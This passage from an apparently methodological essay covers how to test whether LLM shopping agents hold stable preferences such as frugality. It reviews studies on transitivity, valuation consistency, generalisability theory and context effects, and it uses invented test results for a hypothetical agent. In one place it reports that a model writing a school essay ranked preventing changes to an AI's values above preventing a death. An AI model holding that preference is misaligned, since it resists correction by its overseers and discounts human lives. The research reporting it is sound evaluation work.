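| Transitivity | Whether separate pairwise choices fit one order | 0.857 (Claude Haiku 4.5) | 1.000 (four models) |
| Independence | Whether the odds between two portfolios survive the addition of a worse one | 0.122 (Gemma 4 31B) | 0.920 (Llama 3.1 8B) |

(The paper's text gives 0.957 as the lowest transitivity score, but its own table has 0.857.)

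The transitivity scores are high, but they come from a lenient test. The researchers compared only which portfolio a model was more likely to choose, which tests the weak form of transitivity. They first averaged over both orders to remove the effect of position. For the open models, a third of the pairs were easy because one portfolio had a higher return and less risk. The index covered only sets of three in which the first two choices implied a third, so a model choosing at random would score about 0.5, and the tested models scored far higher.

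The independence scores look much worse. An index of 0.122 means that the odds between the two original portfolios change by a factor of about 15 when a third is added, while 0.920 means a change of about 17%. But strong preferences also lower the score, because a model that responds weakly to everything will respond weakly to a third portfolio too. An improvement worth one percentage point of return moved Gemma 4's log-odds by 1.48 and Llama 3.1 8B's by only 0.04. Of the twelve models, Gemma 4 had the strongest response and the lowest independence score, while Llama 3.1 8B had the weakest response and the highest score.

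An experiment in the paper's appendix supports this interpretation. The researchers trained three versions of Llama 3.1 8B to have the same attitude to risk but different strengths of response. Independence fell from 0.948 in the version with the weakest response to 0.496 in the one with the strongest. So testers can't use the index to rank models by how coherent their preferences are. They would do better to express the change as a sum of money, as with position effects, or to count how often the preferred option changes.

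For shopping agents, the most useful result is how often the open models picked the same slot after the two portfolios swapped places. This never happened in 1,260 pairs where one portfolio was better on both return and risk. It happened in 14% of pairs that traded return against risk, and in 42% of pairs that the model's estimated preferences rated as equal. Position therefore decides some choices between portfolios that differ in return and risk, and a choice between cheap headphones and longer-lasting ones is a similar trade-off. The paper says the models' failure to treat identical portfolios equally has no economic consequence because the user gets the same thing either way, but that reasoning doesn't apply when the options differ.

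All twelve models were averse to risk, but that attitude could depend heavily on wording. For a portfolio with a 10% return and a 30% standard deviation, the estimated preferences of Llama 3.1 8B reduced the portfolio's value by about 9 percentage points with the main prompt and about 0.15 points with a terser one. Transitivity was at least 0.99 with both prompts, so the model's choices fit a consistent ranking each time, but the ranking changed with the prompt.

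The models gave one-letter answers to questions about portfolios, so these results don't show how an agent would choose after searching a website and reasoning about what it found. When the researchers asked four small open models to explain their reasoning first, position bias grew in all four. Wadi and Ma's shopping results suggest the opposite, so whether reasoning increases or reduces the bias may depend on the model and the task.

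Evidence from people also suggests that consistency in one setting doesn't carry over to another. Chen and colleagues gave 1,055 supermarket customers 22 investment decisions in an experiment, and compared the consistency of those decisions with that of the customers' meat and vegetable purchases over 24 months. The two scores were uncorrelated, although scores on different experimental tasks were moderately correlated in a second group. Language models may differ from people, but a high score on investment questions is a poor substitute for testing the agent on shopping tasks.

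### One ranking or several

Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, tested the strong form of transitivity. They had seven open models compare every pair within each of four sets: 50 jokes, 50 potential victims of a self-driving car, 50 cities by population and 50 isotopes by half-life. They presented each pair in both orders and with four wordings. In one of the cycles they found, GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete over a male executive, the executive over an old woman, and the old woman over the athlete.

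To see whether noise could explain such cycles, the researchers fitted a model that places every item in a single ranking, then simulated new choices from it. The real choices nearly always violated strong transitivity more than the simulated ones. This was still true when they analysed each wording and order separately, so the violations didn't come only from combining different prompts.

The largest excess violation was for OLMo 3 7B and the self-driving car, where *p*(A, C) fell short of the strong requirement by an average of about 9 percentage points more than noise would explain. For Qwen 3.6 35B and city populations, the excess was 0.02 points, which was statistically significant but would make no practical difference.

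Chawla and colleagues conclude that no single ranking with any independent, identically distributed noise can explain the choices. Their simulation only approximates that family of models, because it makes each choice rate depend on the gap between two items' average win rates. They also state that all random utility models satisfy the strong form, but this is true only with this kind of noise. The mixture of rankings they propose as an explanation is itself a random utility model.

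In their version, the model draws one of up to five sets of scores for each answer. With probability *α* it then flips a coin, and otherwise it chooses according to the difference between the scores:

*p*(A, B) = *α*/2 + (1 − *α*) / [1 + exp(score of B − score of A)]

The final choice rate is an average over the sets of scores, weighted by how often the model draws each one. On the self-driving car question, the effective number of rankings, which gives less weight to rare ones, ranged from 1.0 for Gemma 4 31B to 4.9 for DeepSeek-R1 14B. Models that fit a single ranking, like those in *Utility Engineering*, would average over these differences.

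A model can appear to use several rankings even on factual questions, where values are irrelevant, so several rankings are not enough to show several sets of values. Four of the seven models appeared to use more than one ranking for city populations, and four did for half-lives. DeepSeek-R1 14B placed Denver third among the cities in two of its rankings and 41st in its main one. The researchers call this structured confusion. A shopping agent that sometimes misses the shipping charge could similarly seem to have two attitudes to money.

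The number of rankings is also uncertain. Chawla and colleagues found that a mixture of rankings predicted held-out choices clearly better than a single ranking for the self-driving car and half-life questions. The mixture did little or no better for jokes and populations, even though the mixtures fitted to most models on those questions contained several rankings. The researchers also acknowledge that their method can't distinguish a mixture from one ranking with correlated noise.

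An agent might follow different rankings in different runs, which matters for claims about frugality. An agent that is mildly frugal in every run might buy the plain headphones 70% of the time, and so might one that is strictly frugal in 70% of runs and puts quality first in the rest. The average is the same, but for some users the second agent would ignore price entirely.

### Two ways of asking what something is worth

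A model can also rank options consistently without valuing them consistently. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, gave six models a written description of a user's preferences about flights, apartments and hotels. They asked the models for the most the user would pay for a single option. They also gave the models two options with prices and asked how much the second price would have to change for the user to be indifferent between the two.

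The answers should match. If a direct flight is worth $400 to the user, a flight with a stop is worth $340, and both cost $300, the flight with the stop should have to become $60 cheaper to be an equally good choice. The researchers asked each question 15 times and compared the average answers so that variation between individual answers wouldn't count as inconsistency.

The two methods gave clearly different results in 42% to 88% of 48 comparisons, depending on the model. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 were both above 80%. Ford and colleagues also gave each option the dollar value that best fitted the answers. The typical remaining error was 1.6% to 6.1% of the price for flights and apartments, but 19% to 45% for hotels.

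Qwen 3.6 27B had the fewest clear disagreements but the largest errors for flights and hotels. Its answers probably varied so much that 15 repetitions were too few to establish many of the differences. An erratic model can therefore look consistent when judged only by the number of tests it fails.

Most of these disagreements wouldn't change what an agent bought. The two methods showed clear preferences for different options in only one to six of the 48 comparisons. This is more reassuring for a claim about which option the model ranks higher than for a claim about how much it would pay. A tester who estimates that an agent values an hour of battery life at 33 cents might get a different figure with another method.

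The models were judging what a described user would pay, so these results don't measure the models' own default values. Ford and colleagues also didn't compare the models with people, who are known to give inconsistent answers to questions about willingness to pay.

### Building the tests into web tasks

A tester can run all of these tests on a mock shop. For transitivity, the tester could create five headphones, from $40 with 20 hours of battery life to $60 with 40 hours, in steps of $5 and five hours. Five products form ten pairs. Showing each pair on its own page 400 times, with each product listed first half the time, takes 4,000 runs. Each run should start a new session so that the agent can't see its earlier purchases, and the tester should move the badges between products.

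To test independence, the tester adds a more expensive pair with a shorter battery life to some pages and varies its position. For the budget test, the task could be "Spend up to $20 on coffee and tea for the office", with new prices in every run. The user's description should stay the same throughout, since Andrews cites evidence that giving a model different expert roles makes it less consistent.

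A tester can check how informative a pass is by running the same analysis on three simple scripts: one that buys at random, one that always buys the first product and one that follows badges. If they pass as often as the agent, the test needs more products or more budgets. The tester also needs an agent that ought to pass, such as one told to minimise total cost. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* used a version of this check when it trained a model to have a risk aversion of 0.0045 on its scale and recovered an estimate of 0.00456.

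If the agent fails the strong form, the tester can look for a mixture of rankings by giving it several things to buy in one session. Suppose it chooses the cheaper option 70% of the time for headphones, a kettle and a desk lamp. If the three choices are independent, it will do so for all three in about 34% of sessions. If it adopts one ranking for the whole session, the figure could be as high as 70%. A figure well above 34% doesn't prove a mixture, because the agent may be copying its first choice. The tester can check for this by making the first purchase a product with only one version, priced low in some sessions and high in others, and seeing whether the later choices change.

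## Repeating the test across runs, pages, tasks and model versions

Suppose a tester reports that an agent's preference for the plain $40 headphones "replicated across 400 seeds". The tester may have loaded one page 400 times or built 400 different pages, and the two experiments support different claims. A seed controls the randomness in a run. Sampling seeds vary the model's output, page seeds vary the options shown, and training seeds vary the model itself. A tester can also repeat the experiment with different wording or with another kind of product, scaffold or model version.

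| What the tester varies | What the same result then supports |
|---|---|
| Sampling seed | The agent usually makes this choice on this page |
| Page seed | It makes such choices on other pages built in the same way |
| Task wording | The result doesn't depend on one way of phrasing the request |
| Task domain (headphones, flights, hotels) | A general priority could lie behind the choices, as a value orientation requires |
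| Scaffold | The result belongs to the model and not to one way of connecting it to the web |
| Model version | The result holds for a series of releases |
| Training seed | The training method tends to produce the result |

Repeated runs on one page support only a claim about that page. If the $50 pair has an unflattering photograph there, the agent may reject it in every run because of the photograph rather than the price.

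New pages can also have features in common. Allouah and colleagues randomised their ACES pages, but every stapler page offered the same eight staplers. Their results are therefore weaker evidence of how an agent would behave in shops that sell other staplers.

Varying the training seed means retraining the model from different starting weights or with the data in a different order, which outsiders can't do with a commercial model. Retraining is needed to support a claim that a certain kind of training makes agents frugal, but not a claim about one released model.

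### Four hundred runs on eight pages

Suppose the tester runs the agent 50 times on each of eight headphone pages, and it buys the plain pair in 80% of the 400 runs. If the runs were independent, the 95% confidence interval would be 76% to 84%, above the 70% in the specification for frugality. But the 50 runs on each page share its photographs, brands and descriptions, so they aren't independent evidence about headphone pages in general.

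The intraclass correlation measures how much this matters. It is the share of the total variance in choices that comes from differences between pages. It is 0 if the agent buys the plain pair at the same rate on every page, and 1 if the agent never varies its choice on a given page but chooses differently on different pages. If the correlation is 0.2, the 400 runs carry as much information as

400 / [1 + (50 − 1) × 0.2] = 400 / 10.8 ≈ 37

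independent runs. The confidence interval widens to between 67% and 93%, so the tester can no longer say that the agent meets the 70% threshold. Strictly, the interval should be wider still, because eight pages give a poor estimate of how much pages differ.

A more general formula, which Messing (2026) applies to language models in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, gives the same answer. It divides the variance from each source by the number of times the tester sampled that source. If the total variance is 1, the variance of the average is 0.2/8 + 0.8/400 = 0.027, or about 1/37. More runs on the same pages shrink only the second term, which is already just 0.002.

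| Pages | Runs per page | Equivalent independent runs | 95% interval around 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 50 | 37 | 67% to 93% |
| 8 | 5,000 | 40 | 68% to 92% |
| 40 | 10 | 143 | 73% to 87% |
| 400 | 1 | 400 | 76% to 84% |

Multiplying the runs by a hundred adds almost nothing, while spreading the original 400 over more pages adds a great deal.

A tester who only wants to know about these eight pages can ignore the differences between them, which gives an interval of about 76.5% to 83.5%. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a 2026 publication from the US standards agency, draws the same distinction between a model's accuracy on a fixed set of questions and its accuracy over all similar questions. In one of its examples, a group of models averaged about 83% on two reasoning tasks, but the averages hid a difference in how the results varied. The models were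 more consistent when repeating a word problem about simple tables than when repeating a question about whether an argument is valid, but their accuracy varied more from one question to another on the word problems.

Clustering also affects tests of invariance, though less directly. If the tester runs both versions of every page, a page's general tendency to favour the plain headphones cancels out, but the position effect itself still varies between pages. If that effect has a standard deviation of 5 points across pages, testing eight pages leaves a standard error of about 1.8 points, however many runs the tester adds. A 95% interval then extends 3.5 points either way, which takes up most of the 5-point margin. The estimate of 1,350 runs per version for an equivalence test assumed independent runs, so a tester with only a few pages would need more pages, not just more runs.

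### Why a low temperature doesn't help

Temperature is a setting that controls how randomly a language model picks its next word or word fragment. Lowering it makes repeated runs agree more often, which can look like evidence of a stable preference. For a model that answers with a single letter, the probability of choosing A over B is

P(A) = 1 / [1 + exp(−*d*/*T*)]

where *d* is the difference between the model's internal scores for the two letters and *T* is the temperature. If *d* is 1, the model chooses A 73% of the time at a temperature of 1 and more than 99.9% of the time at 0.1. The model favours A by the same amount in both cases.

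On another page, *d* might be −0.2. The model then chooses A 45% of the time at a temperature of 1, and 12% of the time at 0.1. At a temperature of 1, the two pages show a moderate preference and a near tie. At 0.1, the choices on each page are nearly unanimous, but they go in opposite directions. Lowering the temperature therefore makes runs on the same page agree more and makes the pages look more different. In the extreme case, the agent always makes the same choice on a given page, the intraclass correlation is 1, and 400 runs on eight pages provide no more information than eight runs, one per page.

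A shopping agent usually writes out its reasoning before it chooses, so its purchases won't follow this formula exactly. Messing notes that always taking the most probable word can commit the model, early in a long chain of reasoning, to a step that doesn't reflect its wider range of answers. A temperature of zero also doesn't guarantee identical runs. Messing cites an earlier finding that differences in computing infrastructure alone produced standard deviations of up to nine percentage points in accuracy. The tester should use the temperature the agent will normally run at.

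### Splitting the variance by source

Pages are only one source of variation. An agent might choose plain headphones on nearly every page and still book expensive hotels, and testing it on more headphone pages would not reveal this. Generalisability theory is a method for handling several sources of variation at once. The psychologists Lee Cronbach, Nageswari Rajaratnam and Goldine Gleser introduced it in 1963 for measurements of people, and *The Dependability of Behavioral Measurements* (Cronbach, 1972) set it out at book length.

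A researcher first chooses the object of measurement, which is agents if the aim is to compare how frugal they are. Facets are the conditions that could have been different, such as the page or the kind of product. A G study varies the facets and estimates how much of the variance in choices comes from each one. A D study then uses those estimates to predict how precise other designs would be.

For several agents that shop for several kinds of product, each choice (1 for the plain option, 0 for the better one) is a sum:

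choice = overall average + agent + product + page + (agent × product) + (agent × page) + run

The tester wants to estimate the agent term. The agent × product term is the difference between how an agent behaves with one kind of product and how we would expect it to behave given its general tendency and that product, as when an otherwise frugal agent chooses expensive hotels. The last term includes everything that changes between runs on the same page.

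The generalisability coefficient estimates how well a comparison between agents would carry over to new pages and products:

V(agent) / [V(agent) + V(agent × product)/*k* + V(agent × page)/*m* + V(run)/*n*]

Here V is the variance from each source, and *k*, *m* and *n* are the total numbers of product kinds, pages and runs per agent. A coefficient of 1 would mean that the comparison carries over perfectly.

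The next table uses invented variances of 0.010 for agents, 0.012 for agent × product, 0.020 for agent × page and 0.128 for runs. Product and page differences that affect all agents equally cancel when a tester compares agents, but they matter for a claim that one agent buys the plain option at least 70% of the time. They add variances of 0.008 and 0.012 to the standard error in the last column. (Within one kind of product, these figures give one agent the same intraclass correlation of 0.2 as before.)

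| Kinds of product | Pages per kind | Runs per page | Total runs | Generalisability coefficient | Standard error of one agent's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 50 | 400 | 0.40 | 15.6 points |
| 1 | 8 | 500 | 4,000 | 0.41 | 15.5 points |
| 4 | 2 | 50 | 400 | 0.63 | 9.7 points |
| 4 | 25 | 4 | 400 | 0.74 | 7.5 points |
| 10 | 10 | 4 | 400 | 0.85 | 5.1 points |

With these variances, 400 runs spread over four kinds of product give a better estimate of general frugality than 4,000 runs on headphones. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) applies this logic to benchmarks graded by language models. Only adding graders, not questions, can reduce the error that comes from graders favouring particular systems.

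The calculation depends on how broad the claim is. Brennan (2025), in *Generalizability Theory*, stresses that the investigator decides which conditions belong to the universe. The specification for frugality covers only headphones, flights, hotels and rental cars. A tester who includes all four has no other products to generalise to, and the standard error in the fourth row falls from 7.5 points to about 2.5. However, the tester can't draw conclusions about groceries or furniture from this result.

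A high coefficient can also reflect differences other than the one being studied. *The Dice Roll Method* (Żatuchin, 2026) reanalysed studies that asked language models the same brand-recommendation questions repeatedly. With five runs per question, the coefficient was 0.96 for 250 different questions but only 0.27 for five versions of one question, with a 95% interval from 0 to 0.52. Different questions lead to different numbers of brands, so a few runs are enough to tell them apart. The 0.96 therefore doesn't show whether five runs could tell a frugal model from an extravagant one. The work also needs independent confirmation. Żatuchin is affiliated with a company that sells a product using the method, and withdrew reliability figures from an earlier version because they had come from synthetic data.

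The main source of variation can differ between tasks. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, Messing found that differences between questions accounted for about 80% of the variance of a model's average score, and wording for under 3%. Asking each question three times wasted most of the budget and produced errors 1.6 to 2.4 times as large as a design based on the estimated variances. In a study of safety ratings, the choice of rating model was the largest source of variation.

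For a web agent, only a pilot can show which factor matters most. A pilot with four kinds of product, five pages of each, two wordings, two scaffolds and three runs of every combination would take 240 runs. If the scaffold mattered most, the tester could use the remaining budget to test more scaffolds. Messing treats different scaffolds as different prompts, but a web tester should keep scaffolds and prompts separate, since the page format can change which position an agent favours. In ACES, Claude Sonnet 4 favoured the middle columns in screenshots but the first place in a text list.

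### When the provider updates the model

Allouah and colleagues began their experiments with a preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash. Google replaced it with the official release while they were writing the paper, so they reran some of the experiments. The catalogue was the same, and only the products' positions varied.

| Result | Preview | Release |
|---|---|---|
| Top-row coefficient | −0.071 | 0.586 |
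| Effect of the top row on a product's odds | 7% lower | 80% higher |
| Best-selling office lamp | Torchstar | Sunmory |
| Best-selling toilet paper | Cottonelle | Angel Soft |

The preview favoured the bottom row and the release favoured the top, but the preview's preference was so slight that the release is better described as acquiring a preference than as reversing one. Sales also changed substantially, with one Fitbit watch losing 25 percentage points of market share and a Kenmore washing machine losing nearly 26.

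These results show that the agent's choices changed, but they don't show whether its response to price changed. The comparison didn't vary prices, and the statistical model included any price effect in a constant for each product. An agent could switch from one lamp to another because it now gives less weight to price, or because it weighs brands and descriptions differently.

A second check suggests that a model can change while keeping the same name. The researchers repeated their main experiment in late September 2025, about seven weeks after the first round. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 had barely changed. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the top-row coefficient rose from 0.344 to 0.659, while the price coefficient went from −2.190 to −1.957. Its response to price was proportionately much steadier than its response to position, which is mildly encouraging for a claim that it is frugal. The cause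 of the change is unknown, but Żatuchin points out that providers can alter how they route or process requests without announcing a new version.

For most purposes, "stable" should mean stable within one version. A user who asks an agent to buy headphones today is dealing with one version, and a change after the next update doesn't show that the current version lacks the value. If stability required agreement across versions, nobody could attribute a value to a model until its successor had appeared. Testers should state the version and test dates with the claim, and repeat some runs later to detect unannounced changes.

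A claim about "Gemini" or "web agents" covers more than one version, so it needs evidence from several. Gebreegziabher and colleagues based their conclusion about web agents on one version of each of four agents. Claims about a single version, however, soon go out of date. Google withdrew the Gemini preview, so nobody can now test whether it was frugal.

### Two findings about context

Even a single version of an agent may choose differently depending on its larger task. Two studies seem to disagree about how much the task matters.

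Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, argued that language models have coherent value systems. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and asked 23 models which of two outcomes they preferred. They asked most questions ten times, with the options in both orders, and fitted a Thurstonian model to the answers. This gives each outcome *x* an average utility μ(*x*) and a variance σ²(*x*), and predicts that

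P(*x* over *y*) = Φ([μ(*x*) − μ(*y*)] / √[σ²(*x*) + σ²(*y*)])

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. One set of utilities predicted the choices of larger models better than those of smaller ones. Cycles made up less than 1% of the sampled triples for the largest models.

To test stability, the researchers translated the questions from English into six other languages, changed the punctuation and spelling, reworded the question, and relabelled the options. They also placed some questions after long records of unrelated programming work. The utilities stayed highly correlated, and the correlation between temperature settings was above 0.99. But they ran these checks on only two models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. A correlation across such varied outcomes can also be high because a model always ranks saving a life above receiving a parrot, even if its answers to closer comparisons change.

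In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) gave five models the same pairs of options under different task conditions: writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, or no stated task. The models could reason briefly before choosing, and together they made more than 1.2 million choices.

In one experiment, models compared 15 countries on six traits, such as "better vibes" and higher life expectancy. For each model and trait, the researchers tested whether the choices differed between each pair of contexts, and found a significant difference in 37% of cases. They also checked how much Llama 3.3 70B's choices changed for reasons other than context.

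| What changed, for Llama 3.3 70B | Comparisons with a significant difference |
|---|---|
| Deployment context | 22 of 60 (37%) |
| Wording | 3 of 30 (10%) |
| Temperature | 8 of 150 (5%) |

The temperature result is what chance alone would produce at the usual 5% significance level. The wording result comes from only 30 comparisons, but context clearly had a larger effect.

The other experiment repeated the method of Mazeika and colleagues with 50 outcomes. Rankings from different contexts had an average correlation of 0.96, so the broad order held, but 61% of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two contexts. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 was writing a school essay, it ranked preventing changes to an AI's values above preventing a death in six of seven world regions. It did so for two regions when writing a video script and for none in the other contexts.

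The researchers measured how much the exchange rates between outcomes varied across the five contexts. For each pair of outcomes, they divided one utility by the other in each context, then divided the largest ratio by the smallest. The median, averaged over the models, was 2.47. Individual models' medians ranged from 1.69 for Llama 3.1 8B to 3.68 for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

The 2.47 ratio exaggerates the typical difference because it divides the largest of five values by the smallest. The figure for two contexts at a time was 1.55. Sampling noise also pushes the ratio above 1, and the checks on wording and temperature came from the country experiment, so they can't show how much of the 2.47 is noise. Mazeika and colleagues calculated exchange rates differently, by fitting a curve to the utilities of different quantities of each good and working out how many units of one were worth a given quantity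 of another. A 2.47-fold change in the ratio of two utilities therefore doesn't mean that the number of lives a model would trade changes by the same factor.

The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Both found that the broad order of outcomes held under the changes they made. Trhlik and colleagues showed that the finer details depend on context. The checks in *Utility Engineering* had hardly tested this, because the programming records had nothing to do with the choices. The later study's five models included neither of the two that Mazeika and colleagues checked for stability, so it is also possible that GPT-4o is steadier than those five.

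The invented agent valued an hour of battery life at 33 cents and bought the plain headphones 73% of the time when they saved $10. If it valued an hour at 2.47 times as much in another context, with the same sensitivity to price, it would still buy the plain pair more often than not, but only 57% of the time, well below the 70% in the frugality specification. With the smaller factor of 1.55, it would buy the plain pair 67% of the time. Neither study had agents shop on websites, so the size of the effect there is unknown.

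### Can a trait depend on the situation?

Trhlik and colleagues conclude that preferences belong to a model in a context, not to the model alone. Work by the psychologists Walter Mischel and Yuichi Shoda offers a possible defence of the broader claim. They argued in 1995 that a regular pattern of variation across situations can be a stable feature of someone's personality. For example, a man may be generous with friends and stingy with strangers for decades. His average generosity describes him poorly, but anyone who knows the pattern can predict his behaviour.

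Some evidence about language models fits this idea. All five models favoured Global South countries when writing a video script and Global North countries when given no task, compared with their own averages across contexts. Random variation wouldn't usually push five models in the same direction. The result also shows that a prompt without a stated task isn't a neutral baseline, so a tester who only types "buy headphones" is measuring one context among many.

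The defence is empty if the tester can call any variation a pattern after seeing it, so the pattern has to recur. Suppose two agents produce identical results on a first set of pages, and the tester then builds new pages and rewords each task.

| Larger task | Plain option, first pages (both agents) | Agent X, new pages | Agent Y, new pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping for the home | 88% | 86% | 67% |
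| Restocking an office | 72% | 74% | 85% |
| Buying raffle prizes | 60% | 58% | 78% |
| Choosing items for a news article | 80% | 82% | 70% |

Both agents average 75% on both sets of pages. If there are enough pages for the differences to be reliable, Agent X has a stable pattern and Agent Y doesn't, so the tester can't use the first results to predict what Y will do in an office.

A better test is to predict how the agent will behave in a context it hasn't faced. The results for Agent X might suggest that it spends more when other people will receive the product. If so, it should also choose the plain option less often when buying wedding presents, and the tester should write down how much less often before running that test. If the prediction fails, the four percentages describe only the contexts already tested.

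The agent may also be guessing what each situation calls for. Raffle prizes are meant to impress people, so a user might well want the better headphones. Trhlik and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments can't distinguish a change in a model's preferences from a change in what it thinks the user expects. A tester can state in every context that the same person is paying, will use the headphones personally and has no view on battery life. If the differences between contexts then disappear, they came from guesses about the user. (The news article would need a different instruction, since nobody there is buying anything.)

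If the pattern holds across these tests, the tester still has to describe it accurately. Agent X is less frugal with raffle prizes than with household shopping, but it chooses the cheaper option more often than not in all four contexts, so calling it frugal with exceptions is defensible. An agent that bought the plain headphones 90% of the time for the home and 20% of the time for an office would also have a stable disposition if those figures recurred. But it wouldn't prioritize saving money in general, so the tester would have to describe it as "frugal when shopping for the home".

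## Reading the results together

No single test can show that an agent is frugal, because an agent that isn't frugal could pass any one of them. For example, an agent that always buys Sony headphones passes the invariance tests, and an agent that follows badges can have a consistent ranking. An agent should be described as frugal only if that description fits all the results.

| Invariance | Sensitivity | Consistency | Replication | Description the results justify |
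|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | Fail | Either | Pass | A fixed response, such as always buying one brand |
| Fail | Pass | Either | Pass | A preference for cheaper options mixed with a presentation bias |
| Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | A response to price, but no single ranking |
| Pass | Pass | Pass | Fails on new pages | A local rule that holds for one page |
| Pass | Pass | Pass | New pages, one kind of product | A preference |
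| Pass | Pass | Pass | New pages, every kind of product in the claim | A value orientation |

An agent with a presentation bias may still choose mostly on price if a small price difference is enough to outweigh the bias. When a result is inconclusive, the tester should use the weaker description until there are more runs.

### An invented case

Agent Q and its results are invented. Suppose someone claims that Agent Q is frugal, as the written specification defines the term, with the same 70% threshold and 5-point margin. The tester starts with headphones and uses a new page for every run, doing 2,000 runs for each version of the position and badge tests.

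| Test | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Plain pair at the top or bottom, with a notice that the order is random | 81% and 79% (95% interval for the difference: −0.5 to 4.5 points) | Pass |
| Better pair without or with a best-seller badge, with a notice that badges are random | 80% and 79% (−1.5 to 3.5 points) | Pass |
| Plain pair saves $0, $5, $10 or $20 | 41%, 63%, 80% and 96% | Pass |
| Same pair at $40 plus $12 shipping, or $48 delivered | Buys the $48 offer in 93% of runs | Pass |
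| Five headphones, compared in ten pairs | Favours the cheaper one in all ten, by 67% to 94% | Pass |
| New pages and reworded tasks, two weeks later | 79% | Pass |
| Plain option 20% cheaper, other purchases | Flights 83%, rental cars 77%, hotels 52% | Hotels fail |

The average over the four kinds of purchase is 73%, with a 95% interval of about 72% to 74% from 2,000 runs of each. A tester who reported only this average would say that Agent Q had passed, even though the claim also covers hotels, where the agent is close to indifferent.

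Next, the tester estimates how probable these results would be under each explanation. Some of the probabilities below follow from the design. For example, an agent unaffected by position or badges would pass both the position and badge tests about 91% of the time. The tester lowers this to 0.8 for a frugal agent, which might be slightly biased. Other figures are judgements, which the tester should write down before the runs. An agent that is frugal about only some purchases could reach 70% in one, two or three of the four kinds, so the tester gives "exactly three" a probability of 0.3.

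| Explanation | Position and badges | Price and shipping | One ranking, cheapest first | Exactly three of four kinds | Whole pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frugal about all four kinds | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| Frugal about some kinds | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.19 |
| Guesses that the user wants to save | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.19 |
| Takes the lowest displayed price | 0.8 | 0.01 | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.0004 |
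| Follows position or badges | Under 0.01 | Under 0.01 | Under 0.01 | Under 0.01 | Under 0.0001 |
| Chooses at random | 0.6 | Under 0.01 | 0.001 | Under 0.01 | Under 0.0001 |

The last column multiplies the other four, which assumes that the results are independent once the explanation is fixed. They may not be independent if, for instance, the scaffold dropped the badges from the page text, which would make every badge result worthless. The very small figures are therefore too small, but the shipping test still counts heavily against the lowest displayed price as an explanation, and the position and badge tests count heavily against position and badges.

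If the tester had considered all six explanations equally likely at the start, frugality about all four kinds would now have a probability of about 8%. Frugality about some kinds and a guess about the user would each have a probability of about 46%. More runs of the same tests wouldn't distinguish between these two explanations, because they predict the same results.

### The cost of requiring every pass

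Requiring an agent to pass all four tests limits the risk of calling it frugal by mistake. If an agent lacks one of the four properties, it has a 5% chance of passing the test for that property. It can't pass all four tests more often than it passes that one, so the chance of a mistaken verdict is at most 5%, with no need to correct for the number of tests. If passing any one test were enough, an agent lacking all four properties would be called frugal about 19% of the time, assuming the tests are independent.

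But more agents that are frugal will also fail. If each test has an 80% chance of passing an agent that deserves to pass, and the tests are independent, only 41% of such agents will pass all four. To bring that figure up to 80%, each test must have about a 95% chance of passing them. For the position test, that means raising the number of runs per version from 1,350 to about 2,000. The problem grows with the number of irrelevant features tested. Even at 95% per test, an agent that deserves to pass ten invariance tests has only a 60% chance of passing them all.

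Most of these misses should come out as "undecided" rather than as refutations. With 2,000 runs per version, the interval for an unbiased agent would lie wholly outside the 5-point margin only if the measured difference exceeded 7.5 points, almost six standard errors. A tester who records every miss as a failure loses this protection against false refutations.

These error rates account only for chance variation in the sample. An agent that guesses what the user wants still passes the tests, because it does respond to price.

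### The agent's priority or a guess about the user

In his 2019 paper *Preferences*, the philosopher Francesco Guala gives an example of two people who make the same choice despite having different preferences. Tony prefers the restaurant Pizza Vesuvio but thinks it is closed, so he goes to Pizza Bella Napoli. Vincent goes to Bella Napoli because he prefers it. They behave the same way because choices depend on beliefs as well as preferences. An observer could distinguish them by telling both men that Vesuvio is open.

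The same method works on Agent Q. The tester changes who pays and what the agent has reason to believe about the user, but keeps the two pairs of headphones at $40 and $50.

| What the prompt adds | Prediction if it guesses what the user wants | Prediction if it puts low spending first | Invented share for the plain pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing; the user pays | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Nine in ten similar users would pay $10 for the extra battery life | Below 50% | At least 70% | 58% |
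| The user's employer pays, and the user keeps the headphones | Clearly below 80% | About 80% | 74% |
| A voucher covers either pair in full and expires today | Below 50% | About 41% | 43% |

The voucher makes the saving worthless, since nobody gets the other $10 back. An agent that cares about spending should then behave as it did when both pairs cost $40, and Agent Q nearly does. We therefore can't use this result to separate the two explanations, but it shows that the agent isn't just reacting to a lower number.

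The survey is more informative because it changes what the user probably wants without changing what anyone spends. Agent Q's share for the plain pair falls by 22 points, which means that much of its apparent frugality was a guess about what the user wanted. But it still favours the plain pair, which an agent that was only guessing would not do if it believed the survey. The agent may have some priority of its own, or it may give the survey little weight. The tester can check by changing the number in the survey sentence to five in ten users, and then to all users. If the share keeps falling as the number rises, the agent is using the information.

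Experiments need to control separately for describing a user and for stating her values. Gebreegziabher and colleagues always named a value or preference when they described their user, Sarah. A prompt that only described her would have shown how much of the change in the agent's behavior came from having a particular person to shop for.

The results differ for each part of the claim about Agent Q. Price clearly drives its headphone purchases, and position and badges hardly affect them. It probably has a similar tendency with flights and rental cars, but the tester ran only one test on those. The hotel result refutes general frugality as the specification defines it. The results don't settle whether the tendency is the agent's own, and the survey suggests that it is at least partly a guess about what the user wants. A fair description would be "usually gives up a small extra to save the user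 money on headphones, partly because it expects the user to want that".

### Can a default that yields to instructions be a value?

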